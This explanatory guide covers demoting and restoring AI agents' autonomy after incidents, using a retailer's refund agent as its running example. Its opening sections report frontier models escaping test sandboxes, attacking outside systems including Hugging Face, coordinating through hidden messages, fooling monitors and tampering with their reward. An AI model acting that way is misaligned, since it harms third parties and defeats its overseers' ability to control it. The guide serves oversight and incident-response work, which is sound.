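Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in a way that justifies what it is already doing, and "recklessness", a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. It also said that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they were based only on what Claude said it believed. The research model's decision to stop had seemed encouraging but may have been luck, since the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic restarted its run.

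In the September assessment, Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if Irregular's tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. The July account identified a real cause but gave too little weight to another. The retailer could easily make the same mistake if it found that the order system had returned the wrong record and closed the case without asking why the agent sent a stranger an address that plainly belonged to someone else.

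In one experiment, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5's run near its harmful actions and added a reminder to interact only with the systems named in the task. The table shows how often the model stopped, which is useful for anyone planning to fix an agent with a new instruction.

| Model turns since the reminder | Restarts in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
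| No reminder | 0% |

The agent had a long history of pursuing the attack, and the reminder lost much of its effect within three turns. A refund conversation is much shorter and nobody tells the agent to attack anything, so the same figures won't apply. Even so, an instruction at the start of the prompt is a weak repair for a severe fault. A lookup tool that blocks access to other customers' records works however long the conversation runs.

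In these experiments, a restart from the middle of a run includes the earlier misconduct, which may make further misconduct more likely. Other models graded most of the outcomes, and Anthropic trusts the differences between conditions more than the exact percentages. Anthropic did not find a single root cause in Mythos 5's training. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%, so replacing the model would have reduced the problem but not eliminated it.

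The retailer also cannot safely leave the investigation to another model that reads the agent's reasoning. Anthropic found that its new monitors of this kind would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

### Searching for the same fault elsewhere

Anthropic's first search covered runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator it had asked to investigate, Anthropic discovered that it had misjudged internet access for one set of transcripts. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. Software selected 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider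 search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The retailer should therefore include some agents that it thinks are unaffected in its search. If it believes that only the refund agent can open customer records, it should also check a sample of the other agents' logs. This takes little work and tests the belief that the retailer used to limit its search.

The cause may lie outside the company. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, says Meta disclosed in August that a model in development had broken into an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured its internet access. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that Meta and Anthropic both pointed to the same third-party service. Two companies with different models had similar incidents because they shared a supplier. A retailer that rents its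 order-lookup tool should tell the supplier about a fault quickly, because other customers may have the same one.

Faults can also spread through training. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks in artificial environments. If an environment has a loophole, the model can earn the reward by cheating and may learn to cheat elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an attempt to deal with this before the July disclosures. In February, Anthropic saw signs of such cheating while training Claude Mythos Preview and discarded three days of training. By spring, its staff were creating environments faster than they could check them. They also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it could teach a model to hide its thinking.

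In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including loopholes, broken tasks and faulty configuration. It rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass certification again before it could enter another training run.

Some flawed training environments stayed in use because reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. To test what such environments could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 that it knew allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to that degree. This is good evidence that flawed environments can cause severe misconduct. Anthropic suspects,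 but has not shown, that they contributed to its own incidents.

The retailer doesn't train models, but it may copy the same example conversations into several agents' prompts. If one example shows a clerk skipping the identity check to save time, every agent with that example shares the fault. The retailer should find every agent that had the faulty example and test the corrected version before reusing it.

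### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had more warning than Anthropic but acted on only part of it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events back to May 12, when agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service. In late May, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the later security response did not know about the messages or did not understand their importance.

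On July 4 the agents' activity caused the service to fail. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, blocked a known route to greater access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. It then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. By July 8 the agents had regained internet access and started exchanging messages again. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. On July 19, nearly eight weeks after an OpenAI team first saw the warning signs, an OpenAI security alert led to the investigation that connected its agents to the intrusion.

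The July 5 response repaired the damaged service without recognising that many agents were ignoring the boundaries of their tasks. OpenAI's later investigation found causes in several places:

- **Conduct.** The agents cheated by looking for solutions online, persisted with tasks that appeared impossible, and accepted goals from one another without enough suspicion.
- **Environment.** Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the main evaluation. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed in their messages.
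- **Oversight.** OpenAI had not applied its existing monitoring to these evaluations. By its own estimate, its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

Conduct also depended on the harness. When OpenAI gave a model the prompt and harness of its public ChatGPT product in a test based on the incident, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. An incident with a bare model and a good record in a well-built agent are therefore each weak evidence of how the same model will behave in the other setting.

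Damage from one incident can also contribute to the next. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a different internal model, in a separate test, took advantage of material that earlier agents had left behind. When the refund agent saves a false rule to shared memory, the retailer has to find and delete the rule before another agent uses it, even after removing the refund agent.

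OpenAI had more carefully handled another internal agent, which could work alone for long periods. During limited use by staff, this agent took unwanted actions that pre-release tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that examined whole sessions. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the agent had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks. The successful repair of this agent gave no assurance about the others, which OpenAI linked to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20, the same day it published this account.

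### How long incidents stay hidden

How much to trust a recent clean record depends partly on how long incidents take to discover. Anthropic found its January incident in August and its April incidents in July. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health-statistics site in June, and that the authorities learned of it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

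The refund agent earned its autonomy with fifteen days of apparently clean work. If its worst mistakes take three months to come to light, no one yet knows whether those days were clean. The retailer should keep the agent's logs for longer than the longest plausible delay between a mistake and its discovery, and recheck them when an incident reveals a new kind of failure. For example, a search for other disclosed addresses might show that the agent first disclosed one in its first week.

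### What to stop before the cause is known

An early stop has to be broad enough to cover the plausible causes, because the actual cause is not yet known. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day of its review, before it had confirmed any incidents. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research computing clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. The companies could then narrow the restrictions as they learned more.

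OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, explains how the company lifted its restrictions. OpenAI first restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed each workload separately to decide whether it could safely resume, and some needed further changes. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its defences, tested them with attacks, and extended its monitoring. It did so partly because of the Hugging Face incident and partly because of early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have dangerous cybersecurity abilities. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns.

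The table sets out what the two companies stopped and how far they had resumed by the date shown.

| What stopped | What had to happen before it resumed | What remained stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal cybersecurity evaluations | Live blocking of escape attempts, a review of recent runs, and stronger isolation for high-risk tests | Nothing, by August 31 |
| Anthropic's outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | Testing companies had to adopt new safety practices | Nothing, by August 31 |
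| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | A new monitor, designed so that it would not teach models to evade it | Some environments that needed manual review or an updated monitor, on August 31 |
| OpenAI's research workloads with code or internet tools | An individual review and, for some, stronger isolation | Many Astra workloads, on August 18 |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks of security work and wider monitoring | The largest planned training run, on August 26 |

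The conditions for Anthropic's outside testers addressed the causes it had found in July. By default, a test must have no internet access, and the tester must verify this before every evaluation. Before starting, the tester should confirm that the task has a solution and supervise the model while it looks for weaknesses in the test environment. The prompt must state which systems the model may touch as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone has misconfigured the network. A description such as "You do not have internet access" would then be false. A live monitor must also end any run that leaves its permitted scope. In October, Anthropic shut off live internet access in its internal evaluations.

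OpenAI's August repairs did not prevent another escape. On September 20, an internal research model that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web reached a public chatbot instead. An alert went off within 15 minutes, and someone acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, TechSpot reports, and nobody stopped the run manually until two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had said that for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was in that class, staff did not follow the rule.

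According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's safety case (its structured argument that the training was safe) had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet and monitoring detected the escape, but detection was of little use while the model kept running. A retailer that lists the assumptions behind each permission should include the assumption that it can stop the agent, and should test that assumption.

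After the affected run ended, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Before resuming, it had to verify that it had closed the gap and do more adversarial testing. The pause lasted until October 1. The model that had escaped did not return to training, because OpenAI planned to start a fresh run with improved alignment measures. Resuming work was thus a separate decision from trusting that model again.

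Before OpenAI ended its pause in training, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called a full safety case a goal it was still working towards. On October 23, OpenAI announced that training had resumed, with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

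OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out the controls that followed. Advanced training runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. Models need one review before they move from research to staff use and another before public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

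These controls are stronger than the repairs in July and August because they don't depend on OpenAI having found every route out. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether they work, because the company that runs them also wrote the account. But the sequence of events shows that a repair can fix the known fault and still leave the agent able to cause a similar incident. Before restarting its agent, the retailer should replay the incident with the repair in place and test whether the agent can commit the same kind of misconduct by a different route.

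In the case of the disclosed address, the retailer should first block all twenty copies of the refund agent from customer records, because they share a model, a prompt and a lookup tool. Any other agent with the same credential should lose access too. Refunds depend on those records, so a clerk has to look up each order until the investigation narrows the cause. The retailer should also stop address changes, since a stranger who can obtain a customer's address might be able to redirect a parcel. It should copy the logs, memory and settings before anyone repairs anything, because repairs may erase the evidence needed to find the cause.

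The person on duty needs a working switch and the authority to do this without first proving that the agent was at fault. OpenAI's September run continued for two and a half hours after its alert. In that time, the refund agent would take about 20 more actions at its usual pace, and an attacker who had found a way to obtain addresses could make it take many more.

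## How far to demote, and how autonomy is regained

Blocking the refund agent from all customer records is an emergency measure, and most faults call for a smaller restriction. Usually, software should immediately lower the agent's autonomy level for the type of action that went wrong, and a person should decide when to raise it again. If the cause could affect other types of action, the software should lower the agent's level for those too. Most published rules for agents are proposals that nobody has tested in practice, so the retailer will have to borrow from factory inspection, aviation and medicine, which have used similar rules for decades.

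### Four choices in any demotion

A demotion moves an agent to a lower autonomy level, while a revocation removes all its authority to act. The retailer has to choose how many types of action to restrict, how far to lower the agent's autonomy for them, whether software or a person decides, and whether to act at once or after a review.

The cause of the failure should determine how many types of action to demote. A run of wrong decisions about late deliveries is weak evidence about address changes, so the retailer can let the agent keep its autonomy over those. If a customer's message hijacks the agent's instructions, the agent could misuse any tool, which is a reason to demote everything. A demotion can also cover only part of one type of action. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) presents a design for agents that turn repeated tasks into fixed routines, each with a rule defining the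 cases it covers. Narrowing that rule returns the excluded cases to less autonomous handling without rebuilding the routine. Similarly, the retailer could stop the agent from paying late-delivery refunds on its own but let it continue to pay other refunds.

How far to demote an agent depends on whether the next level down would have prevented the harm. If an agent issues mistaken refunds and a clerk reviewing each one would catch them, demoting it one level is enough. That would not stop an agent from revealing addresses in its replies, because the harm occurs before any refund reaches the clerk. Zhang and Zhang distinguish shrinking a permission from suspending it. Lowering the refund limit from $100 to $20 shrinks the permission, and the agent can still issue a $15 refund. If the agent changes in a way its owner did not agree to in advance, such as a switch to another supplier's model,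 the permission is suspended and even a $15 refund has to wait.

Demoting the agent at once, before a review, is usually right. An agent that handles 200 refunds a day with a 3% failure rate makes six mistakes a day, so letting it keep its autonomy during a two-day review would let through twelve. Demoting it first means a clerk spends nearly seven hours a day approving every refund until the review is done. A review should come first when mistakes are easy to reverse and the signal is doubtful, such as a jump in corrections during a new clerk's first week.

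Sometimes the right response to an error is to check the agent's work more closely while leaving its autonomy level unchanged. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that share work with AI, describes a hypothetical software team that reads 15% of the tests its AI writes. A faulty test turns up outside that sample, but the team catches it before release, so it keeps the AI at the same level and raises the sample to 25%.

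The table applies these choices to the refund agent.

| What happened | What to cut | How far | Who acts, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The running total of failures sets off an alarm | Refunds | A clerk approves each one | Software, at once |
| Mistakes cluster in late deliveries | Late-delivery refunds | A clerk approves each one | Software, at once, if it charts them separately |
| A customer's message takes over the agent's instructions | Everything | The agent only drafts | Software or anyone on duty, at once |
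| The payment tool's code no longer matches the approved copy | Every action that uses the tool | No payments until someone restores or approves the code | Software, at once |
| The agent wrongly refuses one $15 refund | Nothing | A clerk reads a larger sample | A person, at the weekly review |

### Who may lower a level and who may raise it

Many designs let software lower an agent's autonomy level but require a person to raise it. Weber and Taneja do this for each skill, as do Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) in *The Agentic Company OS*, a proposal for running a company's agents from one shared set of documents. But *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, the paper on network operations, describes both demotion and promotion as automatic.

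| | Weber and Taneja | Larsen and Moghaddam | *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has a level | Each skill | Each skill | Each category of incident |
| What lowers it | Too many corrections, or requests too unlike familiar ones | A severe regression | Too many failures within a set time; a surge across all categories can reduce the whole system to giving advice |
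| What raises it | Fewer corrections than before, few corrections overall, a passing quality score if one exists, and a person's authorisation | A person's decision, on evidence the paper leaves open | Sustained results on five measures, including success rate and how often people override the agent |
| How far tested | A small pilot that did not try the demotion rule | Not tested | In live use, but with no published thresholds or demotion results |

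The network-operations paper describes the only system in regular use. It reports that agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood incidents alone and take unnecessary action in fewer than 5% of cases. These results suggest the agents perform well, but they don't show whether the demotion rule ever fired, or whether it fired when it should have.

The main argument for the asymmetry is that if software wrongly demotes the refund agent, clerks do extra work, but if it wrongly promotes the agent, customers or the retailer lose money. The asymmetry also limits what an attacker can gain by tampering with the controls. In Larsen and Moghaddam's design, AI agents may revise a skill's instructions but not the field in the same file that records the skill's autonomy level. Ordinary fixed code checks an approved copy of that field whenever the skill acts. An attacker who fools the demotion software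 can therefore slow the work down but can't unlock more authority. This is still worth guarding against, since too many false alarms could overwhelm the clerks.

Bara makes the asymmetry between demotion and promotion greater. Any team member can demote the AI without approval, and a critical error demotes it immediately. The three promotion steps take at least three, five and eight working cycles respectively, or 32 weeks in total if a cycle lasts two weeks. Bara calls these figures reasoned estimates that still need calibration. The waits look long for an agent that handles 200 refunds a day and may be too short for one that closes three accounts a month, so a count of checked actions would suit both better.

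One condition in Weber and Taneja's promotion rule works poorly for demoted agents. The share of outputs that people correct must be lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier. Three periods after an unlucky cluster of mistakes, an agent will usually meet that condition even if nobody fixed anything. An agent with no corrections in either period can't meet it, because its share hasn't fallen. The retailer should require a low rate of mistakes and drop the requirement to improve.

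An agent can also be demoted before it fails in live work. *Soei* proposes demoting a coding agent automatically when it does worse on replayed cases, for example after a model upgrade.

The rule that only people raise levels has a reasonable exception when outside conditions caused the demotion. Shajari's software automatically restored the trading agent's authority once the market returned to normal and the old evidence applied again. The retailer could likewise let software lift a restriction imposed only because the order system was down. If the agent's own mistakes caused the demotion, a person should decide whether to restore its level, even if the mistakes have stopped.

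### Actions approved before the cut

At 10:00 the agent approves a $90 refund, which goes into a queue for the payment company. At 10:05 the retailer demotes the agent. If the software that processes the queue treats everything in it as approved, it will still pay the refund at 10:06.

Shajari prevents this with a version number for the agent's authority. The number goes up whenever that authority increases or decreases, and each approval carries the number current when the agent received it. In one example, an order approved under version 41 is waiting in a queue when new evidence leads to a lower trading limit for the agent, which starts version 42. The software that sends orders compares the two numbers and refuses the order. The agent may ask again, but the order needs a complete new approval under version 42.

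Shajari tested the refusal with a simulated broker. After a change that cut the agent's authority, the gateway rejected an order carrying the old number and the broker received nothing. After an irrelevant change, the order went ahead. Shajari handed the outdated approval directly to the gateway, so the test didn't include a real queue. The method also can't recall a payment that an outside company has already accepted, and a payment can still go out if the agent's authority is cut just after the check. The retailer should therefore put the check in the payment tool, as close as possible to the moment money moves.

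Shajari's software keeps one number for all of an agent's authority, so reducing the refund agent's authority over address changes would also void every refund in the queue. Keeping a separate number for each type of action would avoid this, but Shajari has not built this.

It is harder to decide whether a clerk's approvals should stand after a demotion. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, records a person's approval, then evaluates the action again under the rules in force at that moment before the action can be released. This is sound if the clerk relied on the agent's summary of the complaint, since the summary may share the fault that led to the demotion. But making her repeat the approval achieves little if she read the complaint and the order herself, because her approval doesn't depend on the agent.

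The demotion must also apply to any helper agents the refund agent has given work to. Zhang and Zhang require a helper's authority to stay within that of the agent that created it, but they leave open how to revoke authority across several generations of agents. Demotion can also leave jobs half done, such as an order that has been cancelled but not refunded. The retailer should keep a list of unfinished jobs and have a clerk complete them, starting with customers the agent has already promised money.

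### Dodge's sampling plan as a demotion rule

In 1943 Harold Dodge, a quality engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a plan for inspecting goods as they come off a production line. The inspector checks every item until $i$ in a row are good, then checks only a random fraction $f$. After finding a bad item, the inspector goes back to checking every item.

For the refund agent, full checking means that a clerk approves every refund, and light checking means that the agent pays alone while the clerk reads a random sample. Suppose the agent fails at a steady rate $p$, and let $q = 1 - p$. The average number of actions in a stretch of full checking is

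$$\frac{1-q^i}{p\,q^i}$$

Each attempt at a clean run succeeds with probability $q^i$, so it takes $1/q^i$ attempts on average. An attempt ends at the first failure or after $i$ clean actions, whichever comes first, and lasts $(1-q^i)/p$ actions on average. Multiplying the two gives the formula. Under light checking, each action has a chance $p$ of being wrong and a chance $f$ of reaching the clerk, so the average stretch is

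$$\frac{1}{f p}$$

The table uses $i = 300$ and $f = 0.1$, with 200 refunds a day.

| True failure rate | Average stretch of full checking | Average stretch of light checking | Share of actions under light checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 350 actions (1.8 days) | 10,000 actions (50 days) | 97% |
| 0.5% | 700 actions (3.5 days) | 2,000 actions (10 days) | 74% |
| 1% | 1,940 actions (9.7 days) | 1,000 actions (5 days) | 34% |
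| 2% | 21,400 actions (107 days) | 500 actions (2.5 days) | 2% |

The rule sorts agents well without anyone having to estimate their failure rates. A good agent works alone nearly all the time, and a bad one almost never completes 300 clean refunds in a row. As long as the clerk catches every mistake in the refunds she checks, the rule also keeps uncorrected mistakes to an average of at most about 0.4% of all refunds, whatever the agent's steady failure rate. The average is highest for an agent that fails about 0.7% of the time. An agent that fails more often leaves fewer mistakes uncorrected, because it spends more of its time under full checking.

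The plan is worse at catching a sudden change. With a tenth of actions checked, the agent makes ten mistakes on average before the clerk finds one, whatever its failure rate. If the rate jumps to 3%, ten mistakes take about 330 refunds, or 1.7 days. Checking a fifth of actions would halve the delay but double the clerk's reading.

The plan works much less well if the clerk is careless. If she notices only half the mistakes she looks at, an agent that fails 1% of the time looks like one that fails 0.5% of the time, and it spends 74% of its actions under light checking instead of 34%. The retailer should therefore plant errors and measure how many she notices before relying on the 0.4% limit.

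Dodge's plan also treats all failures alike and restores light checking without asking anyone first. That is acceptable for $15 refunds if a person has approved the rule in advance. For anything more serious, 300 clean actions should lead only to a review. The plan should not cover disclosures of customers' records.

### Preventing constant changes of level

If the same threshold governs demotion and return, an agent near it will keep changing level by chance. Suppose a clerk checks all 200 of an agent's decisions each day, and software demotes the agent after a day with three or more failures and restores it after a day with two or fewer. An agent with a steady 1% failure rate would have three or more failures on 32% of days and change level roughly every two days, so its reviewers would never know how closely to check it.

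The remedy is to make a level much harder to regain than to keep. Suppose the software demotes an agent only after a day with five or more failures, and restores it only after five days in a row with two or fewer. The agent with a 1% failure rate now changes level about every 19 days. An agent at 0.5% loses its level about once in nine months and regains it within a week or so. One at 3% loses its level in a day or two and has almost no chance of regaining it by luck. Engineers call this gap between thresholds hysteresis, and thermostats use it to keep a boiler from switching on and off every minute.

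ISO 2859-1, an international standard for inspecting goods in batches, applies the same idea in its switching rules. The table gives the rules from the 1999 edition. Tightened inspection makes a batch harder to pass, and reduced inspection examines fewer items.

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two batches fail out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five batches in a row pass |
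| Tightened to a complete stop | Five batches in total fail during tightened inspection |
| Normal to reduced | A long run of good batches, steady production and the consent of whoever is responsible for inspection |
| Reduced to normal | One batch fails, or production becomes irregular |

A supplier usually needs ten to fifteen good batches in a row to qualify for reduced inspection, and loses it after a single failure. As in the designs for agents, a person must approve the move to the most lenient level, but no approval is needed to revoke it. Under the standard, if a supplier doesn't improve, inspection stops completely. It resumes, at the tightened level, only after the supplier has acted to improve quality. The retailer needs an equivalent, because an agent that repeatedly drops back to full checking has a fault that more checking won't fix.

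The retailer can use these rules almost unchanged if it treats each day's refunds as a batch, but the rules assume a continuing series of batches from one process. A new model starts a new series, so five good days under the old model shouldn't count towards the new model regaining autonomy.

Dodge and Mary Torrey published a gentler version of Dodge's plan in 1951. After a failure, full checking returns only if the inspector finds another within the next $k$ sampled items. With $k = 300$, an agent that fails 0.1% of the time keeps light checking for an average of 243 days instead of 50, and one that fails 1% of the time keeps it for ten days instead of five. This version suits small refunds, but not tasks where a second failure would be expensive.

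Shajari suggests waiting periods for the same purpose, and adds that the record of past demotions must be kept where the agent can't edit it. Otherwise, an agent that keeps its own count of clean days could shorten the wait.

### The way back

A demoted agent should regain its level in four steps: someone finds the cause, someone fixes it, the agent works under supervision, and a person grants a new authorisation.

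A clean run can't replace the first step, because it can happen without any repair. If the failures were an unlucky cluster, the next 300 refunds will probably look good anyway, and if the cause was a seasonal kind of claim, they will look good until the season returns. Sometimes the cause is outside the agent, such as an order system that returned the wrong records. Once someone has repaired that system and confirmed that the agent acted properly on what it received, the old evidence applies again and the agent can return without a long period of supervision.

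As with the disclosed address, a limit built into a tool is a safer fix than a new line in the prompt. Both fixes change the configuration, so the retailer should retest the permissions that depend on the changed part. The retailer can also resume the work without restoring the same model, as OpenAI did in October 2026 when it resumed training but left out the model that had escaped.

The supervised work has to include the kind of case that went wrong. If late deliveries are 5% of claims, 300 supervised refunds contain about 15 of them, and 15 cases without an error show only that the failure rate on late deliveries is below 18%. Another few hundred stored late-delivery claims, if handled without error, would lower that limit to about 1%. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for AI agents in power systems, similarly requires evidence for promotion to come from rare operating conditions and doesn't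 count accumulated running hours. For the refund agent, rare conditions might be a product recall, a postal strike or an organised attempt at fraud.

When the results are in, a person decides whether to restore the agent's autonomy. Weber and Taneja require a new recorded authorisation each time, so the one from before the demotion doesn't come back into force. *Making Agents More Consistent* proposes showing the person a short, readable account of what a promotion changes, with the evidence for it. For the refund agent, this might include its renewed permission to pay late-delivery refunds of up to $100, its configuration, the cause and repair of the fault, and the number of supervised cases and mistakes. The paper also notes that moving people from catching errors to authorising changes may not work if they become complacent. A manager who signs every request within a minute provides very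 little oversight, so the signature should come from someone who would have to explain a second failure.

The risk is highest in the first days after an agent regains autonomy, so the retailer should restore it in stages. The agent might pay up to $20 on its own for the first week, with a clerk reading half the cases, and then up to $100, with a clerk reading a tenth. If nobody finds the cause of the mistake, the agent should stay at the lower level, or the retailer should give it a narrower task in which the same mistake can do little harm.

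### What pilots and doctors have to show

Pilots lose privileges through lack of practice, and how they regain them depends on how long the lapse has lasted. Under 14 CFR 61.57, a US pilot may carry passengers only after making three takeoffs and three landings in the previous 90 days in the same kind of aircraft. A pilot who falls short can still fly alone, and so can regain the privilege without putting passengers at risk. To fly on instruments in poor visibility, a pilot needs six instrument approaches and some related exercises in the previous six months. If this requirement has lapsed for more than another six months, practice is no longer enough and the pilot must pass a proficiency check.

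Three landings alone would be almost worthless as statistical evidence, since a pilot who botched half of all landings would still have a one-in-eight chance of making three good ones. The three-landing rule works because the pilot already holds a licence, and the landings only confirm that a known skill is still there. An agent that has been idle but whose configuration hasn't changed is in a similar position, so a few dozen supervised refunds may be enough. After a repair or a new model, the old record is much weaker evidence, and a few dozen won't be enough.

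Airline pilots also face regular checks however much they fly. US airline captains must pass a proficiency check every year, with another check or a simulator session in between. A simulator can produce an engine failure on takeoff, which a captain might never meet in a career. A pilot who fails a manoeuvre may get extra training on the spot and try again. The examiner may also ask for other manoeuvres, and a pilot who still falls short can't fly for the airline until passing a new check. Likewise, if the refund agent fails a retest on an invented approval, the examiner should also try forged photographs and threats to complain before concluding that it falls for only that trick.

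Hospitals grant doctors privileges to perform particular procedures, much as the retailer authorises its agent for particular types of action. In 2007 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, introduced "focused professional practice evaluation", a time-limited review of a doctor's work. It applies whenever a doctor, however distinguished, receives a new privilege, and when a concern arises about an existing one. Colleagues may watch the doctor operate, read case notes, use simulations or ask for an outside opinion. An experienced surgeon who starts using a robotic technique might have a colleague present for the first several operations.

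The doctor can usually keep working during the review, so the hospital has an option between doing nothing and taking a privilege away. The retailer could use the same option when complaints about one kind of refund rise but stay below the alarm threshold. For two weeks, a senior clerk would check every such refund after payment against criteria set in advance, and the agent would keep its level of autonomy unless she found a serious fault. Hospitals also struggle to review doctors who rarely perform a procedure, and the retailer will have the same trouble reviewing the agent's rare account closures.

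The comparison with both professions no longer holds after the repair. A retrained pilot is the same person, so earlier years of flying still count, but a repaired agent is a new configuration whose record counts only in part. Retraining also tends to last, whereas the next prompt edit can delete an agent's repair, which is another reason to keep the failure among the stored cases.

### Whether autonomy should lapse on its own

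An agent's permission to pay refunds can have good reason to expire after 90 days without use, even though a pinned model doesn't lose skill without practice, which is why pilots' privileges lapse. Customers, products and methods of fraud change, and the supplier may have altered the systems that run the model. Nobody watches an unused permission, and it is just as useful to an attacker as one in regular use.

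In *Earned Autonomy*, Schachter describes a personal system for AI assistants in which trust fades with disuse. The system counts successes and failures for each kind of task. After a week without an update, it multiplies both counts by 0.95 every day. The success rate stays the same, but the total shrinks, which raises the uncertainty about the agent. An agent may act alone only if its success rate is at least 85% and its uncertainty, calculated as 2 divided by the total count, is at most 0.15. An agent with 85 successes and 8 failures would keep its 91% success rate but lose permission to act alone after about 45 idle days. The system also stops treating a recurring action as routine if it hasn't come up for 60 days.

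Schachter reports that after a supplier updated its model, one agent's emails to publishers got worse, and within two weeks the system had moved it from acting alone to drafting. Schachter attributes the demotion to the fading of old evidence. As described, though, that rule fades only idle counts, so the demotion may have come largely from a different rule, which gives a rejection twice the weight of an approval. This is one developer's account and gives no figures for the episode, but it is a rare report of automatic demotion working in practice.

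Expiry can also depend on use. Zhang and Zhang give each permission a budget of actions instead of an end date, and note that a permission could have both. At 200 refunds a day, a budget of 6,000 lasts 30 days. A hijacked agent that issued 1,000 refunds an hour would use it up in six hours, whereas a 30-day permission would let it continue for the rest of the month. At $100 each, those 6,000 refunds would still cost $600,000, so the retailer also needs a daily budget. A limit of 300 refunds a day would leave room for a busy day and cap the loss at $30,000 a day.

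For the refund agent, a sensible combination would be a daily budget, suspension of any type of action it hasn't used for 90 days, and a full annual review. The agent could regain a suspended permission after a replay of stored cases and a few dozen supervised actions. The periods are guesses, and rarely used permissions such as account closures may need longer ones.

The retailer can demote its agent only if someone can take over the work, and people's skills fade without practice. In *A-CPES*, the two highest autonomy levels depend on a regular drill in which operators withdraw the agent and measure whether the staff on duty can take over in the time originally allowed. Staff lose that ability during long periods without trouble, and none of the agent's own measurements reveal the loss. One day each quarter, the retailer could have its clerks handle all 200 of the day's refunds. At two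 minutes each, the refunds take nearly seven hours. If the clerks are out of practice and need five minutes each, the same refunds take almost 17 hours, and the retailer would struggle to demote the agent when it needed to.

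## What demoting too readily costs

A false demotion is the demotion of an agent whose true failure rate is still acceptable. Suppose each review costs $2, including the clerk's time and an allowance for the customer's wait. Having a clerk review all 200 daily refunds again then costs the retailer $400 a day, and experiments suggest that a reviewer who has clicked through dozens of routine requests misses most of the dangerous ones. Some faults still warrant immediate demotion. For small mistakes that the retailer can reverse, a lower refund limit, a delay or a larger review sample often gives similar protection for less money.

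### When a review pays for itself

Reviewing an action is worth the cost if

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the agent's failure rate, $d$ is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, $L$ is the loss per error and $c$ is the cost of a review. Suppose a mistaken address change sends a $500 order to a stranger. If the clerk catches 60% of errors, a $2 review pays once the agent fails more than $2/(0.6 \times 500)$, or about 0.67%, of the time. If she is tired and catches only 10%, the threshold is 4%. An agent that gets 2% of address changes wrong is therefore worth reviewing with an alert clerk but not with a tired one.

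| Error | Loss | Break-even failure rate, 60% caught | Break-even failure rate, 10% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken refund | $30 | 11% | 67% |
| Order sent to the wrong address | $500 | 0.67% | 4% |
| Customer's records given to a stranger | $50,000 | 0.0067% (1 in 15,000) | 0.04% (1 in 2,500) |

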